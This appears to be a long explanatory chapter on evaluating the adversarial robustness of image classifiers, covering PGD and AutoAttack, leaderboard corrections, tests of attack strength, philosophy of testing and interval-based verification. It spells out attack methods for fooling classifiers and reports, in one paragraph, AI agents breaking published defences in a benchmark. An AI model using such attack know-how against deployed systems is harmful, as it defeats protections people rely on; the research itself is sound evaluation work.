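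One reply is to deny that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and adjust the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. The other reply is to find the step in the proof that fails. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest out flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. The speaker then restricts the formula to solids that can be flattened in this way. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation.

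Both replies narrow the conjecture. The added condition is better because it explains the failure and because anyone can apply it to a new solid without first counting its corners, edges and faces. An improvised definition gives no such guidance, and its author can change it again when another counterexample turns up.

Replies to adversarial examples divide in much the same way. "No realistic attacker would make that change" is monster-barring if the developer decides what counts as realistic only after seeing the image. Human labels supply a real missing condition, which limits the claim to every x′ in B(x) that people still read as y. Judges can apply this condition without knowing the classifier's output. The amended claim is narrower, since it no longer covers the 3 that became a 5. The Sabre reply is harder to classify. The claim kept its wording while "Sabre" came to refer to a different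 program. That looks like redefinition, but it would have been a simple correction if the original experiments had used the missing component.

Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, applies Lakatos to computer security in general. One of his examples is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had formally proved to keep information confidential. Four years later, an attack called Spectre extracted secrets by measuring small differences in execution time. Confidentiality turned out to need a condition about timing, which the proof lacked. Böhme recommends that developers respond to a successful attack by repairing both the system and the method meant to protect it, to cover the most general form of the attack. They should then verify the system and attack it again.

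A repair produces a new claim if it changes the classifier f, the input x with its label y, or the perturbation set B(x), since the pointwise claim is about all of these. Retraining changes f, even if the training method is the same, and so does adding a rounding step. Certificates and failed attacks for the old model then give no definite information about the new one. The developer should run the old counterexamples on the new model, but classifying them correctly is weak evidence of robustness, since the developer knew about them when making the repair. Fixing only the evaluation code leaves f unchanged, so the claim is the same and the old counterexamples still refute it.

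Reducing ε while keeping the model also makes a new claim, but a weaker one, and some of the old evidence carries over. A certificate at 0.3 also holds at 0.2, because the smaller perturbation set lies inside the larger one. A counterexample at 0.3 refutes the new claim only if it changes no pixel by more than 0.2.

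## Turning counterexamples into an upper bound on robust accuracy

Every test image with a checked counterexample lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy. To get the lowest bound possible, an evaluator attacks every image in the test set and counts the ones the model still classifies correctly under attack.

### Projected gradient descent

Most evaluators search with projected gradient descent (PGD), the method behind Athalye's guacamole cat. PGD needs a loss function, a formula that turns the classifier's scores into a single number that is higher when the classifier does worse on the correct label. It then looks for a point in B(x) where the loss is high:

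1. Pick a random starting point in B(x).
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull any value that has crossed the limits back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Run the classifier on the result. Stop if the label is wrong, and otherwise return to step 2 until the allotted steps run out.

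In symbols, with P for the pull-back in step 4:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

The name says "descent" because going uphill on the loss is the same as going downhill on its negative.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to train networks and to test them. Their MNIST network had an accuracy of 98.8% on unperturbed images. At an ε of 0.3, accuracy fell to 95.6% with a single step of size ε, 93.2% with 40 steps of 0.01, and 91.8% with 100 steps. PGD only follows the local slope of the loss, so it can stop at a local peak where the label is still correct. Evaluators therefore restart it from other random points. With 20 starts per image, accuracy fell to 90.4% for 40 steps and 89.3% for 100.

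Attacks can also find more counterexamples by choosing better starting points. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) describes an attack that uses two of its steps to reach starting points with more varied network outputs. This lowered the accuracy under attack of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group from 46.06% to 44.45%, without increasing the total number of steps.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the computer rounds that probability to exactly 1, the gradient can be zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this in a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. The network's accuracy was 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack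 and 41.16% under a similar attack with a different loss.

No single loss seems to be best for every network. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the best of three losses lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.62%, and that switching between losses during the search lowered it to 44.50%.

### Counting an image as lost

An image counts against robust accuracy if the classifier mislabels it unaltered, or if any attack, using any loss and any starting point, finds an adversarial example for it. Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on five images that the classifier labels correctly. One attack uses the margin loss, the highest score for an incorrect label minus the correct label's score.

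| Image | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Random search | All three together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | lost | survives | survives | lost |
| 2 | lost | lost | survives | lost |
| 3 | survives | lost | survives | lost |
| 4 | survives | survives | lost | lost |
| 5 | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

A paper that reported only its strongest attack would give a robust accuracy of 60%. But the evaluator has counterexamples for four of the five images, so robust accuracy is at most 20%. It doesn't matter which attack found each counterexample, because a real attacker could run all three and use whichever worked. Random search is the weakest attack in the table, but it is the only one that broke image 4. Averaging the three scores would be even worse than reporting the strongest attack, because adding a useless attack would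 raise the average.

In practice attacks overlap more than this, but the difference can still matter. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with a published robust accuracy of 66.9%. Separately, the attacks gave robust accuracies of 69.62%, 66.77%, 29.73% and 29.10%. Together they gave 26.93%, because the network classified 217 of the 10,000 test images correctly under the strongest attack but not under at least one of the others.

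### Why the figure can only fall

Let S be the set of attacks tried so far. Let aᵢ(S) be 1 if the classifier labels image i correctly and no attack in S has found an adversarial example for it, and 0 otherwise. Now add more attacks to get a larger set T. If aᵢ(T) = 1, then no attack in T has succeeded on image i. Every attack in S is also in T, so aᵢ(S) = 1 as well. Hence aᵢ(T) ≤ aᵢ(S) for every image, and averaging over the images gives:

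robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under T ≤ accuracy under S.

Later work can therefore lower a published figure but never raise it, as long as the model, the test images and the perturbation set stay the same.

The upper bound may appear to rise because PGD starts from random points, so a second run may miss images that the first run broke. The old counterexamples still count, so they are worth saving. Alternatively, some of the old counterexamples may fail the checks, for instance because they lie outside the perturbation set. In that case, the old figure wasn't a proven upper bound.

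### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed many inflated figures on badly chosen step sizes and losses, and on papers that relied on PGD alone. Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
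- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss, aiming in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, whereas PGD looks for a high loss within a fixed ε.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and uses no gradients.

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", where logits are the classifier's raw scores. In its simplest form, for an image that the classifier still gets right, the loss is −(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃), where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in descending order. Scores of 12, 8 and 2 give −4/10 = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the loss nor the label. Cross-entropy does change with scale, and here the multiplication makes the other labels' probabilities so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds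 them to zero and the gradient vanishes.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The figure for one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to 0.00%. But for more than half of the models the drop was less than five points, including a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, whose figure fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. They also tested nine models with random components, and all nine figures fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

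For the one exception, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 52.84%, while the original paper had reported 52.81% after an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. If both tests used the same network and images, 52.81% remains the tighter upper bound.

### The leaderboard in 2026

That was the state of the field in 2020. RobustBench now lists each CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy known from any attack. In April 2026, the top model at an ε of 8/255 was still a network from 2024, with 73.71% accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, describes how it was trained. According to the leaderboard, the training used 300 million extra synthetic images.

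Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% with further scaling. They also showed people some of the attacked images that fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too, because some of these images no longer show what the originals did. So even a perturbation limit of 8/255 may be slightly too large for CIFAR-10. Leaving such images out could raise the 73.71%, but the claim would then be narrower.

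A later attack changed the ranking of the entry now in second place. This entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network, and AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 75.28%, enough for first place. A version of APGD with BPDA, the wrapper from the Sabre dispute, then lowered the figure to 73.10%. RobustBench records larger corrections further down the leaderboard. One model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial images made for the network it was based on. A k-Winners-Take-All model fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mostly or entirely because of extra restarts. Many other corrections are tiny. The top figure on another RobustBench leaderboard fell from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in a test set of 10,000.

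### Two networks under attack for years

Mądry's group also invited the public to attack two of its networks, in *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Each contest fixed the network, the 10,000 test images and the perturbation set, with an ε of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Entrants submitted a file with one altered version of every test image. The organisers checked that the changes were within the limits and ran the network on the altered images.

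At first they kept the networks' weights (the numbers set in training) secret, but they published a digest of each model file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the file. When they released the files in late 2017, anyone could confirm that these were the networks the early entrants had attacked.

The MNIST leaderboard for attacks with full access includes these entries:

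| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| 6 November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| 13 August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| 28 August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| 14 January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| 30 August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

Restarts alone accounted for 290 images on the first day. New attacks then added only 162 more over nearly four years, and the organisers stopped taking entries in May 2022. The slowdown doesn't show how close 88.00% is to the true robust accuracy.

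The best entry submitted while the weights were secret left the network with 92.76% accuracy, which is also a valid but loose upper bound. The leaderboard scores each file separately, so it doesn't apply the per-image rule across entries. If an older file broke even one image that survived the Guided Local Attack, the combined figure would be below 88.00%.

The upper bound on the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy started at 47.04% in December 2017, under 20 steps of PGD. An entry of 21 August 2018 lowered it to 44.71%. Three days later the same entrant submitted ordinary PGD with 10 restarts, which only reduced accuracy to 45.21%, so the bound stayed at 44.71%.

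*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy from 44.51%, set by the best attack known at the time, to 44.03%. Its MultiTargeted attack uses a separate loss for each wrong label. AutoAttack's 44.04%, published about five months later, appears to be for the same network, since Croce and Hein compare it with the same starting figure of 47.04%. RobustBench lists 44.04% as the best known figure, which is one image too high if the networks are the same.

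### From the test images to all images

These figures are upper bounds for particular sets of images, but Mądry and colleagues define their training goal as an average over the whole population from which the images come. The population's robust accuracy is the probability that the pointwise claim is true for an image drawn from it at random. A test set is only a sample, so its figure has a sampling error. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly drawn images, the usual 95% margin is about:

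1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At an accuracy of 70%:

- with 1,000 images, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.21/1,000) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points
- with 10,000 images, it is 1.96 × √(0.21/10,000) = 0.009, or 0.9 points.

Suppose a model scores 70% under attack on 10,000 images, with a margin of error that gives an interval from 69.1% to 70.9%. This interval estimates the model's accuracy against the same attacks on the whole population. Its upper end is also an upper bound on the population's robust accuracy, at about the same level of confidence. But robust accuracy could be far below the lower end, because the attacks may have missed adversarial examples for any number of images. Testing more images narrows the interval but doesn't make the attacks stronger.

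The rule that a figure can only fall doesn't apply to population estimates either. An evaluator who gets 70% on 1,000 images and then 71.5% on all 10,000 has made no mistake, because the first thousand may have been harder than average. This matters when comparing published figures, since some papers test only a subset. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet images and measured 27.6% for a model with a published figure of 33.38%. Even if the original paper had used a different random thousand, the 95% margin for the difference would be only about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 5.8-point gap.

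The formula also assumes that the test images played no part in building the model. Researchers have spent years comparing methods on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and keeping the methods that scored well, so a leading model will probably do somewhat worse on new images than its test score and margin suggest.

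## Judging an attack that finds nothing

The leading CIFAR-10 network keeps the correct label on 73.71% of the test images under the strongest attacks on record. For each of those images, either the perturbation set contains no adversarial example, or it contains one that the attacks missed. The attacks produce the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how likely the attacks were to find an adversarial example if one existed.

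### Obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave a name to the amount that an attack misses. The adversarial risk of a classifier is its worst loss within each perturbation set, averaged over images. An attack measures the loss only at the points it finds, so its figure is at or below the true one. The difference is the classifier's obscurity to that attack:

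obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured by the attack.

If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a correct label as 0, the true risk is 1 minus robust accuracy, and the measured risk is 1 minus accuracy under attack. Obscurity is therefore accuracy under attack minus robust accuracy. A network with 60% accuracy under an attack and 45% robust accuracy has an obscurity of 15 percentage points to that attack. It may have a much lower obscurity to another attack.

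Nobody can compute obscurity without knowing the true robust accuracy, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound. If one lowers the 60% to 50%, the obscurity to the original attack is at least 10 points. Uesato and colleagues obtained such bounds for five defences:

| Defence | Dataset and ε | Original type of attack | Stronger attack | Obscurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% | over 65 points |
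| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | under 47% | above 0 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% | over 35 points |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | 75 points |

These results are from 2018, but the denoiser's 75% is still a good example of how weak a failed attack can be as evidence of robustness. The denoiser is a network that cleans up each image before a classifier sees it. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose developers did not know which defence they faced. Its developers had also tested it with images made to fool the classifier without the denoiser, and almost none worked. But the denoiser and the classifier together form one larger network, and when Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the whole network, accuracy fell to 0%.

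PixelDefend adjusts each image to look more like the training images, through a long calculation that leaves PGD without a usable gradient. Uesato and colleagues instead used the SPSA attack, which estimates the gradient by comparing the classifier's scores at pairs of nearby points. They rebuilt PixelDefend with a different method of adjustment, so their figures apply only approximately to the original. SPSA was also slow, and a longer search might have found more adversarial examples.

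They did not expect adversarial training to hide many adversarial examples, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. They called this "far from conclusive", and their caution was justified, because AutoAttack later lowered the published figure for a similar network from Mądry's group by three percentage points.

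### What a failed search is worth

Random trials are the weakest kind of search. A million trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding a one-in-a-billion failure, and a tester would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance.

A million trials without a failure support the weaker claim, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 3 in every million variants fail. But the perturbation set of a CIFAR-10 image can contain 17 to the power of 3,072 images at an ε of 8/255. An attacker needs only one failure, and if 3 in every million of those images failed, the number of failures would have about 3,775 digits.

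Bayes' theorem shows how much a failed attack should raise a reader's confidence that an image is robust. Suppose a model classifies 100 unaltered images correctly, and 50 of them have an adversarial example somewhere in their perturbation sets. An attack that finds an existing adversarial example 90% of the time will find 45 and miss 5. Of the 55 images that survive it, 50 are robust, so a reader can be 91% confident that any one of them is robust. An attack that succeeds only 10% of the time will find 5 and miss 45. Of the 95 images that survive it, 50 are robust, so the reader's confidence rises only from 50% to 53%.

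In general, let q be the probability, before the attack, that the image has an adversarial example, and let d be the probability that the attack finds one if it exists. After a failed attack:

probability that the image is robust = (1 − q) / ((1 − q) + q(1 − d)).

| Chance of finding an existing adversarial example (d) | Starting from 50% belief in robustness | Starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
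| 0.1% (a million random trials, failure rate one in a billion) | 50.03% | 10.01% |
| 10% | 53% | 11% |
| 90% | 91% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

Repeating a weak attack helps only if the attempts fail for different reasons. If we start out 50% confident that a model is robust, and each attempt has a 10% chance of breaking a non-robust model, ten independent failures raise our confidence to 74%. If all ten fail for the same reason, such as a missing gradient, our confidence rises only to 53%, as it would after one failure. This is why Carlini and colleagues advise against running many nearly identical attacks.

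The starting belief about whether a defence is robust matters as much as the attack, and the field's record is poor. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts three well-known studies in which attackers got past 30 of 32 defences: all ten detection methods in one study, seven of nine defences from one conference in another, and all thirteen later defences in the third. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

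These counts are of whole defences, not single images, and they probably overstate the failure rate, because researchers tend to pick defences they expect to break and rarely publish attacks that fail. Adversarial training and its variants have held up far better than other methods, so a new adversarially trained network is more likely to be robust, before it is attacked, than a new way of cleaning up images.

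### Planting adversarial examples

The hard part is estimating d. Carlini and colleagues describe checks that can reveal a low d. For example, an attack should succeed almost every time when ε is very large, and a gradient-free attack should rarely succeed where a gradient-based one fails. They also suggest trying the attack on deliberately broken models.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), turned that suggestion into a standard procedure, the binarization test. It replaces the last layer of the defended network so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then checks whether the original attack finds one. For each test image, the tester does the following:

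1. Draw random altered versions of the image. Some lie well inside the perturbation set (inner points), and at least one lies on its edge, where the change is as large as ε allows.
2. Run all of them through the network without its last layer, and record the numbers that come out.
3. Train a new last layer on those numbers, to answer 0 for the original image and the inner points, and 1 for the edge points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
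4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the modified network. It succeeds if it finds any point in the perturbation set that gets a 1. At least one exists, because every edge point does.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack used, and record whether any of them gets a 1.

The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. Most of the network is unchanged, so an obstacle that kept the attack from finding adversarial examples in the original network will usually still be there.

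The success rate of the random search indicates how hard the test was. If random points succeed nearly as often as the attack, passing is weak evidence that the attack works. The tester can make the test harder by adding inner points, which leave less room for errors, or easier by adding edge points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If it never does, the attack has failed the test. If it does, its success rate should still be well above that of the random search.

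A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples are points that the detector accepts. In the second, the attack has to find points that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector will often fail this second version.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. The remaining two had no known break:

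- A defence by Sarkar and colleagues had a published robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its attack found a planted example for only 4% of the images. The evaluation code had left part of the network free to change during the attack. With that fixed and more steps, the attack scored 1.0 on the test and lowered robust accuracy to about 1%.
- A detector by Yang and colleagues had a published robust accuracy of 99%. Its attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy to below 12%.

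The test caught eleven of the thirteen evaluations, all of which turned out to be flawed. This result measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation. It doesn't show what share of all published evaluations are bad or how often a good one would fail, though four of the improved attacks did fail the test despite breaking their defences. Their counterexamples are still valid, and failing only suggests that a better attack might find more.

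The two flawed evaluations that passed show some of the test's limits. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label. On images that the classifier already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this flaw, because the modified classifier labels every original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

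An attack that passes may still miss adversarial examples that are harder to find than the planted ones. The planted ones lie on the edge of the set, and a simple last layer can tell them apart from the inner points. Real ones need not be like that, and complete verifiers have found some that gradient attacks missed. So a reader can't use a score of 0.95 as d in the formula above. A score of 0.04 is more useful, because if an attack misses 96% of the adversarial examples planted for it, its failure to find others should barely change the reader's belief about whether the model is robust.

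### Whether a flaw in the test is enough

Zimmermann and colleagues address who has to prove what by comparing a proposed defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. Suppose somebody claims to have proved that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of solution. Mathematicians would read the proof and reject it once they found the faulty line, and the conjecture would go back to being unproved. They would not require a critic to refute the claim by finding a fast method for one of the hardest problems with easily checked solutions.

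Critics of a defence usually have to meet a higher standard than its developers, because they are credited with a break only if they produce adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues think this should be reversed. In their view, a defence should count as not robust until its developer argues convincingly that it is, so showing a flaw in the evaluation should be enough to set the claim aside. They accept that the defence may still work.

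The effort that attacks take supports their view. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues observe that academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. They also tried to run the code of 211 defence papers and managed it for only 46, after a few hours' work on each. They stress that this doesn't make the other papers wrong. But if only a counterexample counts against a defence, nobody can criticise one that can't be run or that nobody has bothered to attack.

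The argument for demanding a counterexample is that it settles the matter, since anyone can check the image. A flaw in an evaluation is harder to judge, because it may not have affected the result. Carlini and colleagues offer a checklist for evaluations, but warn that some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training by Mądry's group, don't meet every item on it. A reviewer who rejected every imperfect evaluation would therefore have rejected adversarial training, one of the few methods that lasted.

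The comparison with mathematics also has a weak point, since a proof without errors establishes its theorem, but an attack without errors that finds nothing doesn't establish robustness. If the evaluation of a defence had to meet the standard of a proof, only certificates would count. It is reasonable to ask a developer for evidence that the attack would probably have found an adversarial example if one existed.

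The two sides are answering different questions. A serious flaw in the evaluation is enough to show that nobody should rely on the published figure, but only counterexamples show that the figure is false. Under the formula, discarding a bad test returns a reader to the belief they held before it, which may already be low. The score of 0.04 was reason enough to stop citing Sarkar and colleagues' 60.15%, but it took a working attack to show that the true figure was about 1% or lower.

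### Corroboration and severity

Karl Popper and the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo both hold that passing a test counts in a claim's favor only if the test was hard to pass. They disagree about what makes a test hard and what passing one shows.

Popper called a theory corroborated if it had survived severe tests. He considered a test severe if the theory predicted a result that would be unlikely on background knowledge alone, and he required the tester to be sincerely trying to refute the theory. Corroboration is a report on past performance, not a probability that the theory is true, and Popper denied that it gives a positive reason to expect future success.

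According to Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test if the result fits the claim and the procedure would very probably have given a worse fit had the claim been false. Passing such a test is evidence for the claim. The test's severity depends on the procedure's real error rates, whatever the tester believed or intended.

Popper's and Mayo's accounts differ when an attack has an undetected bug. Suppose a defence's developers sincerely try to break it and fail, which surprises everyone because most new defences are broken quickly. The robustness claim then seems to be corroborated on Popper's account, but on Mayo's it has passed no severe test, because the buggy attack would have failed on a vulnerable network too. A follower of Popper can reply that the corroboration disappears once the bug is known, since the attack's failure is then unsurprising. But someone first has to measure what the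 attack can find. Mayo's account seems the better guide here because it makes that measurement part of the test.

Severity also depends on the exact claim. The million random trials were a fairly severe test of the claim that at most 3 variants in a million fail, but they barely tested the claim that no variant fails.

Even so, it is hard to give an attack a single severity. The pointwise claim is false whether a tenth of the perturbation set is misclassified or only one isolated image is, and an attack that is almost certain to succeed in the first case might be almost certain to fail in the second. Any figure for severity therefore depends on an assumption about what the missed adversarial examples would be like. If an attack passes the binarization test and then finds nothing, that is good evidence against adversarial examples about as easy to find as the planted ones, but much weaker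 evidence against harder ones.

Mayo also leaves out the starting belief, because she objects to treating the failure rate of other hypotheses as the probability that this one is false. A Bayesian would answer that a buyer who knows that most similar defences failed should take that into account. In the table above, a buyer who starts with a 10% belief that a defence is robust should raise it only to 53% when an attack with a 90% chance of breaking a non-robust defence finds nothing. The Bayesian answer is better for somebody deciding whether to rely on a defence. A paper can serve both kinds of reader by reporting how well its attack finds planted examples and leaving the starting belief to them.

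### How severe routine tests are now

An attack's name is a poor guide to its severity. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks with the same limit on computation. It scores each attack by how close it comes, across a range of ε, to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, one library's implementation of APGD scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Even a score of 100% would only mean that an attack matched the best result among the attacks tested.

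Routine tests now overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained networks by a modest amount that is easy to measure. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images at an ε of 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under 100 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack. Differences of this size can change a ranking, as when one network beat another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but lost by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

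The gaps are much larger for purification defences, which clean up an image in many small random steps before classifying it. An exact gradient has to pass back through all of those steps, and storing them takes a lot of memory, so many evaluators used approximations. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) avoids storing every step by recomputing them as needed, which roughly doubles the running time. One defence, with 1,500 steps, scored 49.80% under an approximate attack and 6.08% with exact gradients, on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images. The fair comparison is with 49.80% rather than the published 54.9%, which was for a slightly different model.

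Du and colleagues also found the opposite error, which makes a random defence look weaker than it is. Such a defence can mislabel an image once by bad luck, and an attack that stops at the first wrong label counts that as a success. Du and colleagues instead ran each attacked image through the defence 50 times and used the combined prediction. Under this check, an earlier attack on a diffusion-based purifier (one built on an image generator that works by removing noise) left 61.57% accuracy, compared with 46.88% in the original paper. Some of that difference may come from other changes in the set-up. Their own attack lowered accuracy to 42.75%.

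Some developers already use the stricter test. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) evaluates its new purification defence with exact gradients, 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack called DiffBreak lowered the robust accuracy of two diffusion purifiers to 0.0%. But DiffBreak limits how different the image looks, not how much each pixel changes, so this result doesn't refute a claim of robustness at an ε of 8/255.

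A fixed set of attacks can also become a less severe test as developers find new kinds of defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) discusses classifiers with extra "dummy" labels. A standard attack searches for any label other than the correct one and ends at a dummy, which does the defender no harm. According to the paper, standard tests therefore severely overestimate the robustness of these defences.

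Automatic screening for weak tests would help, but there is still little evidence for it. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a tool that looks for gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead to them. Talluri reports that the tool was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure doesn't show how many cases the tool missed, which a reader would need to know before trusting a network it had cleared. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and its results need independent confirmation.

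Language models may change how much work a serious attack takes. In the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code of existing defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. Their best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that had been rewritten as exercises, but only 37% of those in their original research code. The strongest single model on the original code, Opus 4, broke 30%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably do better.

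Such an agent's failure to break a new defence is still weak evidence of robustness. If the agent has a 37% chance of breaking a vulnerable defence, its failure would raise a 50% probability of robustness to 61%. The agent's real chance may be somewhat higher than 37%, since some of the defences it failed to break may be sound. Agents that are cheap to run would also weaken one of the arguments for accepting a flaw in the evaluation in place of a counterexample, because a critic who suspects a weak evaluation could more often produce the counterexample as well.

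## Proving robustness to get a lower bound

An attack runs the network on one altered image at a time, so it leaves almost all of the perturbation set B(x) untried. A verifier calculates with ranges instead of single values. It starts with the range of each input value, works out a range for every number the network computes from them, and ends with a range for the margin, which is the correct label's score minus a rival's score. This final range contains every margin the network can produce on B(x), and may contain some it can't. If the whole range lies above zero, the correct label beats that rival on every image in B(x), even if B(x) has infinitely many members. If this holds for every rival label, the result is a certificate.

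### Interval arithmetic

The simplest verifier uses interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network, layer by layer. Most of the networks that people verify alternate between taking weighted sums, with fixed weights, and applying a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(s) = max(s, 0).

A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at the low end of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the high end. If p and q both lie between 0 and 1, then 2p − 3q + 1 is at least 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and at most 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. A ReLU turns the range from −2 to 3 into the range from 0 to 3.

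A very small network shows what this method loses. It has one input, x, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 (an original input of 0.5 with an ε of 0.5), and its margin is

m = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5.

The two ReLUs are separate units with the same input. They always cancel, so the margin is 0.5 everywhere and the pointwise claim is true. But interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is m ≥ 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The margin could equal −0.5 only if the first unit output 0, which needs x = 0, and the second output 1, which needs x = 1. No x satisfies both conditions, but the verifier still can't certify the input because the bound is below zero.

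A second network has margin m = 0.5 − ReLU(x). Interval arithmetic again gives a lower bound of −0.5, but here the bound is exact, since at x = 1 the margin is −0.5 and the label is wrong. A verifier using this bound therefore returns "cannot certify" both for a robust network and for one that has an adversarial example. A verifier is incomplete if it can leave a robust input uncertified however long it runs.

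### Branch and bound

Smaller ranges give better bounds. Cutting the range of x in half gives m ≥ 0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0 on the lower half and m ≥ 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0 on the upper half. That just misses, because a margin of zero is a tie. Quarters are enough:

| Range of x | Lowest first unit | Highest second unit | Bound on m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
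| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

Every x is in one of the quarters, so m ≥ 0.25 on the whole range, which proves the claim. The true minimum is 0.5, but any lower bound above zero is enough to prove it.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier bounds the margin, stops if the bound is above zero, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats the calculation on the parts not yet proved robust. It can also run the network at points in those parts to look for adversarial examples. On the second network, no amount of splitting will prove robustness on the piece that contains x = 1, but a single run at x = 1 refutes the robustness claim.

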